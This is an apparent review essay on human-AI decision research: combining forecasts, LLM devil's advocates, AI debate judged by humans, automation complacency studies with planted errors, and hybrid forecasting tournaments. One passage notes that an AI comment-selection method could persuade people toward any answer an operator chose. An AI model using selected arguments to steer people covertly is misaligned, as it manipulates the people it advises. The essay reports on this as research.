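A simple division of labour did about as well as the formula. The AI decided the cases where it was confident, and people decided the rest after seeing the AI's probability. In a second round of the experiment, hiding the probability from people made no detectable difference to accuracy, so almost all of the benefit came from dividing up the cases. The August 2026 version of the paper estimates that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol would give people a much smaller but still substantial share of the cases, and that the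 result would be only negligibly better than having the AI decide them all.

Both the radiology and the fact-checking experiments indicate that people who see an algorithm's answer combine it with their own less accurately than a formula would. The gain from using a formula is limited, however. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the radiology formula scored 0.88 and the AI alone scored 0.85. Agarwal and colleagues fitted the formula to the same cases they scored it on, which raises its score a little.

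A formula with fixed weights still can't make full use of private information about a single case. The engineer who knows about the contaminated soil could beat the formula by adjusting the algorithm's forecast only for the soil. Most participants in the demand experiments did not adjust forecasts this way on their own, but they came closer once they knew what information the algorithm had.

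## Experiments in which the algorithm is told to object

Since people often combine an algorithm's answer badly with their own, some researchers have tried adding a voice whose job is to disagree. Organisations have long done this with a devil's advocate, a group member who argues against whatever the others favour. The idea is that a group that settles on a favourite early stops mentioning facts against it. An objection prompts people to look for those facts, delays agreement and makes them give reasons.

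*Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with no experiment, proposes that language models raise objections when people use an algorithm's predictions. In this setting, developers mostly use language models to turn the algorithm's technical output into readable explanations, which can make a wrong prediction sound more plausible. Suh and colleagues would instead have the model point out where the prediction is uncertain and what small change in the data would reverse it.

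### Sincere and assigned dissent

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) summarises older studies in which devil's advocates led human groups to re-examine their plans more often and make better decisions. But in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people who really held a minority view prompted more and better thinking in others than people who only played devil's advocate. The study measured ideas, and better ideas need not lead to more accurate forecasts.

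People assigned to object may argue less convincingly because they don't believe what they say, and they may worry about annoying their colleagues. A language model doesn't have to maintain relationships with colleagues, but it may also argue less convincingly for a position it has been assigned. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own answers. The judge in that study was another model, so the result may not hold for human readers.

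### Devil's advocates in group discussions

Chiang and colleagues ran the most direct test, with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. Each group predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw an algorithm's recommendation, discussed the case in a text chat and voted. In some groups, the language model GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate, arguing against either the algorithm's recommendation or the group's initial majority. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion. The other groups had no devil's advocate.

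Of the four versions, only the one that argued against the algorithm throughout significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which for yes-or-no predictions is at most about seven percentage points. The result only just reached significance, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.269. With four versions tested, one result like this could easily be chance. Arguing against the majority made no clear difference.

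The researchers also weakened the algorithm deliberately by training it without any Black defendants who had few prior offences. In the experiment, it was right on only 37.5% of such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. A useful devil's advocate should have helped most with these cases, but the improvement came mainly from the other defendants, and no version significantly reduced the groups' acceptance of wrong recommendations. GPT-3.5 had the algorithm's recommendations but no information about its training data, so it had little basis for identifying the weak cases.

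Groups in the most accurate condition rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did. Reported workload was otherwise similar across conditions, although these groups wrote about 200 more words. Some participants complained that the model repeated itself or asked about facts that nobody had. Suh and colleagues cite a similar pattern in earlier research, in which people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

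Two experiments with groups whose members had unequal power measured only impressions and participation, because their tasks had no right answer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose bonus depended on the seniors. A model objected to the emerging consensus after about every eight messages. Satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, while workload and how safe people felt speaking up did not change significantly.

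A larger experiment also let juniors send their objections privately to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in 24 groups. Juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Because the model had also been told to object, seniors could not tell when an objection came from a colleague who really disagreed.

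The largest gain in accuracy comes from an experiment in which objecting was only one of the model's tasks. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing them. GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without the model and 56.5% of groups with it, and reported workload did not differ.

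It is impossible to say how much of this gain came from the objections, because nearly everyone also received summaries. The measure counted a group as wrong if one member voted differently. Groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may come from more agreement rather than better individual judgments.

### Debates before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. AI safety researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Experimenters usually compare debate with a single adviser, a model assigned to argue for one answer, which is correct about half the time.

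Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. In each session, the person answered, questioned one or two GPT-4o models over three rounds, and answered again. The models could cite reference sources.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. The debater was Claude Opus 4.5, and each person judged only one debate. The five experiments had 507 participants in total.

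| Experiment | Help given | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate did better in both experiments, but the second comparison overstates its advantage. The people who saw debates began ten points behind those who had an adviser and finished nine points ahead, so the difference in final accuracy is about half the difference in improvement. Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

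The single adviser is also a weak standard of comparison. It argues for the wrong answer half the time, so it is much less useful than an ordinary algorithm, which recommends the answer it rates most likely. Debate that beats this adviser may not beat ordinary algorithmic advice or a plain average. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's stated confidence after a debate had a Brier score of 0.231, far better than the 0.335 after a single adviser but only slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

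Carro and colleagues review earlier debate experiments, which had mixed results. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Without such an advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. One study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

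### When the model is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to ordinary advice. They told 192 people that a language model was right most of the time. Each person got four questions, drawn from law, medicine and the invented language Lojban and chosen so that the model was right on three. Everyone could question the model freely, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. This was meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

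People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone was right 75% of the time. The arguments made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer. People who read them were also more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. But their Brier scores were about 14% worse. People who had not seen the arguments trusted the model more, which usually helped. An organisation that needs probabilities could therefore lose accuracy by showing its forecasters the case for both sides, even if this made them better at catching the model's errors.

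In the second study, people had more time and could check the model's claims online. The 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes researching each one. All of them saw GPT-4's answer, and half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that would help to test it. Experts judged that when the answer was wrong, at least one question on the list was likely to point towards the error. Even so, accuracy did not differ significantly, at 73% with the list and 74% without it. People in both groups became more confident in the model's wrong answers after doing their research.

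Adding more analysis didn't help either in *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), in which 284 people predicted incomes or reoffending with an algorithm's recommendation. Some also read GPT-4's comments on how each fact about the person being judged might have led to the recommendation, either one at a time or all together. Neither format significantly changed accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. The comments were meant to explain the recommendation, so this result isn't direct evidence against using objections. But opposing arguments from the AI also brought no clear overall gain in the fact-checking experiments described earlier.

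Some kinds of challenge may help people working alone on some tasks. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Ma and colleagues used a simple text-classification task to compare an AI that recommended an answer, one that listed points for and against each answer, and one that challenged the user's choice. Each had advantages and drawbacks.

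### What an automatic objection can tell people

Suppose an algorithm is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a model objects to all 100 answers. Because the model objects to right and wrong answers alike, an objection alone doesn't change the chance that an answer is wrong, which remains 20%.

Unlike objections made on instruction, sincere objections show which cases to check, even to someone who hasn't read the arguments. If the independent person in the hybrid confirmation tree example objects only when they disagree with the algorithm, the algorithm is wrong in 43% of the cases they object to and 8% of the rest. A trader who bets against a forecast gives a similar signal, because a bad bet loses money.

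An automatic objector can therefore help only through what it argues or what it prompts people to do. If people rely on its arguments, they must find objections to wrong answers more convincing than objections to right ones. Let *h* be the share of wrong answers people abandon after an objection and *f* the share of right answers they abandon. In the example, they gain 20*h* correct answers and lose 80*f*, so *h* must be more than four times *f*. In general, the ratio of *h* to *f* must exceed the algorithm's odds of being right. If the algorithm's accuracy rises to 90%, the ratio must exceed nine.

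In 223 of Rahman and colleagues' sessions, the single adviser happened to argue against the person's first answer. People abandoned 62 of their 83 wrong answers (75%), but also 71 of their 140 right ones (51%), and their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. They abandoned wrong answers at about 1.5 times the rate of right ones, and needed a ratio of about 1.7 to break even. If people abandoned the answers of an 80% accurate algorithm at the same rates, accuracy would fall to about 54%. They would probably trust a good algorithm more than their own first guess and switch less often, but the ratio would still have to exceed four for accuracy to improve.

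So the arguments must be easier to judge than the original question. If a model objects to an 80% forecast for the rail line on the grounds that big projects often run late, the engineer learns nothing, since the same could be said of every line. But the engineer can check within minutes an objection that the signalling contractor has filed for bankruptcy. This may be why debate worked when debaters could quote a hidden text. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, by contrast, people had no outside source for checking arguments about law or Lojban grammar.

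However, an objection with no useful content can still help if it prompts people to share what they know. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, the model was given none of the candidates' ratings, but when its messages went to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without the model. Similarly, a model's question about what could delay the line might prompt the engineer to mention the bankruptcy, although a checklist might work just as well.

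### Objecting selectively

A system could make its objections informative by raising them only when an answer is likely to be wrong. Córdova and colleagues used a simple version of this, in which GPT-5 scored how useful each kind of message would be and sent a counterargument only if that option scored highest and above 70 out of 100. Rapid agreement without discussion of alternatives raised the counterargument's score. But people also agree quickly on easy cases, so speed is a rough guide to error. The experiment also didn't compare this system with one that objected every time.

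Li and colleagues tested a more precise method. Their system used a statistical model to predict what a person would have answered alone, then combined that prediction with the algorithm's recommendation. If the combined answer differed from the recommendation, the system chose comments by GPT-4 to steer people away from the recommendation, and if the two matched, it chose comments to support it. A second model, trained on how earlier participants had reacted, predicted which comments would be most persuasive.

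In an experiment with 844 people across the two tasks, comments selected this way significantly improved accuracy on both tasks over the same kinds of comment shown in random order, and they reduced over-reliance. On income predictions, they also beat the algorithm's recommendation without comments, but Li and colleagues report no such significant gain for reoffending. Under-reliance did not fall significantly compared with the other forms of AI help. People also read fewer comments, about three per income case instead of five. The advantage remained in a further experiment that gave everyone about the same number of comments, so the choice of comments mattered.

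The comments shown were more likely to support the recommendation when it was right. For income predictions, 51% supported it when it was right and 21% when it was wrong. For reoffending predictions, the figures were 50% and 37%, so the comments were a weaker guide to which recommendations to reject.

However, the system already had a combined answer before it chose any comments. Li and colleagues used that answer as the target because such combinations are often more accurate than either party alone. An organisation could adopt the combined answer or show it to people openly, and the experiment did not test whether persuading people with selected comments works better than either of these options. Li and colleagues also warn that the method could steer people towards any answer its operator chose, including a wrong one.

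## Experiments on complacency with planted algorithm errors

To find out whether people have stopped checking an algorithm's output, researchers plant errors in it and count how many people notice. The errors are necessary because, when the algorithm is right, an engineer who checks its forecasts against the project files submits the same numbers as one who signs them without reading them.

### Why the algorithm has to fail

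According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions count checking too little as complacency only if it makes the person perform worse. That can happen only if the system makes an error that the person could have caught. Researchers can also record how people check, for example by tracking their eyes, but such records don't show how much checking is enough, and people can look straight at an error without noticing it.

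Good algorithms seldom err. If an algorithm errs on 2% of cases, an experimenter needs about 1,000 cases to see 20 errors. Most experimenters therefore let the system work well until people come to rely on it, then insert errors at preselected points. They compare how many errors people catch under different conditions. The most useful comparison is with people who judge the same cases without an algorithm, because people might get some of those cases wrong even on their own.

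Planting an error is harder in forecasting. If a forecast gives a rail line an 80% chance of opening on time, a late opening doesn't make the forecast wrong, since one in five lines with that forecast should open late. So the planted error has to be one people could recognise before the outcome is known, such as a forecast based on another project's schedule.

### Cockpit simulations

The method goes back to *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

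After about 20 minutes, people caught far fewer of the routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it changed. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures efficiently however reliable the routine was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were attending to other tasks.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review also traced complacency to competing tasks. It found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that practice alone does not cure complacency. If competing tasks are the cause, a forecaster who reviews one forecast at a time is less likely to become complacent than one who reviews dozens between other duties.

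*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared people with and without an automated aid. In a flight simulation, eighty students each handled 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

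Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. But over all 100 events they responded correctly to about 89, compared with 84 for students without the aid, because it helped with the other 88. People can evidently stop checking a system that they know to be fallible, since these students guessed that the aid was only about 82% reliable. It was actually 94% reliable, both at announcing events and at giving the right instruction.

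### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Implied accuracy over the 40 cases |
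|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 70% of the 40 cases, and only the most experienced group did about that well.

The radiologists never rated the images without suggestions, so the fall from about 80% to 20% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged the lack of unaided ratings as a limitation, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to a real product.

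In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and read them again six weeks later with a real AI product. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed 14 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 women without cancer. The readers' median sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their specificity on the women it wrongly flagged rose from 21% to 39%.

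The false marks did not lead to more false recalls. Both changes mean that readers recalled fewer women. Since everyone read without AI first, some of the drop in sensitivity may reflect readers being more cautious about recalls the second time. Eye-tracking gave some evidence that they also searched less. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, a small difference compared with the fall in sensitivity.

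The researchers suggest that developers should focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. However, cases with more marks take longer to read. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

Less experienced readers may not dismiss false marks so easily. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked a scan, inexperienced readers rated it unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without the AI. The most experienced readers stayed at 63%. Experience may help more when an algorithm marks something than when it marks nothing, because the reader can examine the mark.

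All these experiments included many planted errors, so their results do not show the overall effect of using the algorithm. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers assessed 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were more accurate on average with the AI than without it.

### Loss of skill

People may also miss an algorithm's errors because they have become worse at the task. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this among doctors who regularly used an AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% after. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news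 site, gives a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

In this observational study, the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods or to colonoscopy with or without the AI. The drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but a heavier workload or a change in which patients had colonoscopies without the AI could also have caused it. The study measured how well doctors worked with the AI switched off, which is different from how well they catch its errors when it is on.

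By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study as a sign that doctors learn from the AI over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) nevertheless claims that, for people who supervise AI systems in general, "Oversight degrades the overseer." The colonoscopy results are too mixed to establish that. If the claim is true, it would also weaken the hybrid confirmation tree, which depends on how accurate people are without the algorithm.

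### Agreement, over-reliance and detection

Researchers have proposed many ways to keep people alert. A method may seem to succeed because people agree with the algorithm less often, accept fewer of its wrong answers, or get better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones, but only the last of these means that they detect errors better.

Suppose an algorithm is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer can reject any of its answers. The first row of this table shows the reviewer's usual behaviour, and the others show three possible effects of a new design.

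| Effect of the design | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Right answers rejected (of 80) | Cases of agreement | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 92 | 80% |
| Less agreement only | 4 | 12 | 84 | 72% |
| Less over-reliance | 8 | 12 | 80 | 76% |
| Better detection | 8 | 4 | 88 | 84% |

In the third row, the reviewer catches twice as many errors only because they reject answers more readily. Their signal-detection sensitivity, *d′*, is about the same as before, and accuracy falls because they also reject eight more right answers. An experimenter who reported results only for the wrong answers would see the same improvement in the last two rows.

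The balance also depends on what happens after a rejection. If the case goes to a colleague, rejecting extra correct answers takes more time, but the colleague can restore them. If the reviewer's answer is final, each correct answer rejected becomes an error.

### Answering first and forced pauses

A commit-first design hides the algorithm's answer until the person has recorded their own. It is one of several cognitive forcing designs, which interrupt people's habit of accepting advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. One required an answer first, one imposed a 30-second wait, and one showed the AI's advice only on request.

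The three designs together reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explained advice. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more. But people liked the most effective designs least, so an organisation might struggle to keep them in use. Because the main comparison combined all three designs, it is weak evidence for the pause alone. A pause also takes the same time whether or not the forecaster uses it to think, and 30 seconds on each of 200 forecasts adds up to 100 minutes.

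Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the commit-first design on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. Better error detection would have reduced agreement mainly when the AI was wrong, so this result does not show that answering first helped them catch its errors. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Answering first did not make the task take longer.

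Answering first also doesn't guarantee that people will re-examine a case once they see the algorithm's answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then reconsidered them with an AI. When they changed a rating, they said they trusted the AI more than themselves about as often as they said it had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason they gave.

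Yaniv's experiments suggest another drawback of a commit-first design, because people who had formed an opinion first gave too little weight to other people's opinions. But the design also gives the organisation a record of an independent judgment. The organisation can average that judgment with the algorithm's, or send disagreements to a second person, even if the first person would have used the advice badly.

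### Warnings, uncertainty cues and training

In a second experiment with the flight simulation, Skitka tested simpler remedies on 144 students. One group saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Another learned in training that they must verify every instruction. A third learned this too, along with how people over-rely on automated aids and how to avoid doing so.

Neither the on-screen prompt nor the order to verify had a clear effect. Students who learned about over-reliance followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they did not miss significantly fewer of the events that the aid failed to announce. A trained person can check a wrong instruction, but a missing one gives no cue to check. The result is more encouraging than the 2010 review's conclusion that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, but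 it applies only to wrong instructions.

General warnings did little to help radiologists either. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports one study that varied how much explanation came with an AI's suggestions and another that tried to put radiologists in a more positive or more sceptical frame of mind. The radiologists still followed both right and wrong suggestions.

A cue that varies from case to case could help more, because it can show people where to check. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which 404 people answered medical questions with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less and were more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear", had a weaker effect that could have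 been due to chance. Such cues help only if the system signals doubt more often when it is wrong. People must also use uncertain advice well, which the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment did not do.

Training can also include actual failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. With so few people, the experiment provided little evidence on whether they also caught more of its errors. Dratsch and colleagues instead began with ten correct suggestions, much as a vendor might in a demonstration.

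### Planted test cases

Airports keep planting errors after training ends. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes how baggage scanners insert false images of weapons among the real X-rays. This is meant to counter the low-prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss things they rarely find.

Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* that people miss targets more often when targets are rare, mainly because they become less willing to report one, not because they see less well. Short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a better threshold for reporting targets when these became rare again. Planted cases should therefore make people more willing to raise an alarm, but also lead to more false alarms.

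An organisation could do the same with an algorithm's forecasts. Suppose the algorithm gives 1,000 yes-or-no forecasts a year and 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches 5 of the errors but also rejects 10 right forecasts. The organisation then adds 40 planted errors and tells the reviewer afterwards which ones they missed. If the reviewer now catches 8 of the real errors but rejects 30 right forecasts, the change corrects 3 more errors and introduces 20 more. It may still be worthwhile if each rejection leads to a second look, or if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. The organisation must also pay for 40 extra reviews and make sure that nobody acts on the planted forecasts.

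The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A reviewer who learns to spot forecasts based on the wrong schedule won't necessarily notice that the algorithm has no information about a contractor's bankruptcy. Even so, planted errors would let an organisation measure how well its reviewers check forecasts before a real failure occurs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls for this kind of measurement when people supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

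### Whether a second checker helps

The usual argument for a second checker is the same as the one for the either-party rule. Two people who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if they worked independently. They catch fewer if they overlook the same errors, or if each relaxes because the other is checking.

Skitka's second experiment tested this by having some students work alone and others in crews of two. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues later published the results in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Both crew members had to monitor the instruments, while one also steered and the other did arithmetic problems. Overall, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If each crew member missed 31% independently, a crew would miss only about 0.6 of the six. But crews did no better than individuals on these events or on wrong instructions. With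 48 crews and 48 individuals, an improvement that large should have been visible.

The arithmetic may have distracted the second person, but other experiments show that people also check less when someone shares the job. In simulations of a chemical plant that Cymek reviews, people verified fewer of an automated system's decisions when they had a partner. In one study, two people together verified no more decisions than one person working alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it is more likely when nobody can tell who did what or when people feel their partner's work makes their own unnecessary.

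In another study that Cymek reviews, the effect of checking second depended on how reliable the first checker was. People who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not.

Cymek then tested whether seeing the first checker's findings affects the second checker. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a rare letter E, either alone or as one of a supposed pair. When neither could see the other's marks, they worked as hard as people on their own. Individuals found 40% of the targets. Two people's combined results included 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent individuals. The second search nearly doubled the time per image, from 8.0 to 15.3 seconds, and false alarms rose from 1.6 to 3.0 per 320 images.

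In the second experiment, second checkers saw marks that supposedly came from a first checker. The marks were all correct until the final quarter, when the supposed first checker missed all nine targets. Second checkers found an average of 3.05 of these and people working alone found 3.21, a difference that could easily be chance. Second checkers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first checkers. Pairs again found far more targets than individuals. However, with about 19 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate loss of alertness.

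In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students inspected circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half checked boards on which a robot had already marked the defects it found. The robot found 91 of the 96 defects and missed five near the end. Students checking after the robot caught an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone caught 4.2. Both groups spent similar amounts of time and uncovered nearly all of each board, so the students working with the robot apparently looked but paid less attention.

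The robot and the person together still found about 94 of the 96 defects. People working alone found 84% of those five defects, and at that rate they would have found only about 81 of the 96.

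## Forecasting tournaments with people, algorithms and both

In a forecasting tournament, organisers put the same questions about future events to many forecasters and score the answers once the outcomes are known. Nobody can look up the answers. A tournament can also last for months, which gives people time to learn what an algorithm does well.

### IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether statistical models could improve the forecasts of large groups of people. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the competing systems, SAGE, in a trial that ran from April to November 2019. The trial had 398 questions on topics such as elections, flu cases, oil prices and earthquakes. The forecasters came from an online marketplace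 for paid tasks and earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts.

SAGE used statistical models both to advise people and as part of a pool of forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned 547 people to three versions of the website. The first showed historical data, the second added a forecast from ARIMA, a standard method that extends past patterns in a series of numbers, and the third also let people switch models and adjust the settings. Only 177 of the questions had these charts and forecasts, because many of the others had no obvious data series.

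The system then pooled the human forecasts with the statistical ones. It kept the most recent 40% of human forecasts and gave more weight to people who had good records or updated often in small steps. In the best version, a statistical forecast counted as much as eight average forecasters on questions with a data series and four on the rest. According to *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (2024), another system in the competition, MATRICS, also gave people machine guidance before pooling the forecasts.

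SAGE's best version had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% lower than the 0.3398 of the best human-only system. (The competition's scale ran from 0 to 2, which doubles the usual score for a yes-or-no question.) The human-only system used a separate group of 538 people, who saw no charts or models. But SAGE's best version used both groups' forecasts, so it had about twice as many people as the human-only system.

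Benjamin and colleagues estimated that SAGE's pooling method, applied to the human-only group's forecasts, accounted for 31% of the gain. Adding SAGE's own forecasters brought the total to 97%, and adding the statistical forecasts to the pool supplied the last 3%. The statistical forecasts may have contributed more than that, because many of SAGE's forecasters had already seen them. Even so, most of the improvement could have come from having more people and averaging their forecasts better.

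Forecasters who saw the models' statistical forecasts as advice did slightly better on average than those who saw only the data, but only the most skilled did better than the human-only group. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020), Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues studied how people in the competition used the models. Their engineering school, USC Viterbi, reports that forecasters used the models less than the researchers expected and readily dismissed a model's forecast when it contradicted their own view.

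USC Viterbi also reports that people and models together beat the models alone. But in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, the competition's best statistical models were more accurate than the hybrid confirmation tree. The results may differ because SAGE had to answer every question, including the many for which it had no good statistical model.

### Language models as assistants and as a crowd

Forecasters can discuss a question with a language model, which they cannot do with a statistical model. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an assistant to consult. One assistant had instructions based on the habits of superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. The researchers told another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no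 numerical forecasts.

Both of the stronger assistants, including the deliberately poor one, made people's forecasts between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group's. The poor one may have helped because it could still supply facts and arguments, or because it gave people a number to start from. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since the control group's model was weaker and gave no numerical forecasts. The experiment also used only six questions, and leaving out one with extreme results raised the gain to 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the poor one.

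Schoenegger and colleagues expected the assistants to make people's forecasts more alike and so less useful to pool, but their data did not consistently support this. They measured the gains against people using a weaker model, so the results don't show whether people with an assistant forecast better than the assistant alone.

Language models can also use human forecasts to improve their own. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues first pooled the forecasts of 12 language models on 31 questions and found that they did not differ significantly in accuracy from the pooled forecasts of 925 people. They then showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them update their own. This improved both models' accuracy by 17% to 28%. Averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than these updates, so the models, like people, used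 the advice imperfectly.

Newer models have overtaken the ones in these experiments. In a 2023 tournament, GPT-4 did not significantly beat a forecaster who answered 50% every time. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds track progress since then on ForecastBench in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, had a Brier score of 0.117, and an early version of Grok 4.20 reached 0.102 a year later. Superforecasters still led by 0.017. Bastani and colleagues projected from the trend that models would catch up in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

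### How accurate the best systems are now

The best systems matched superforecasters a few months sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several language models with web searches. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

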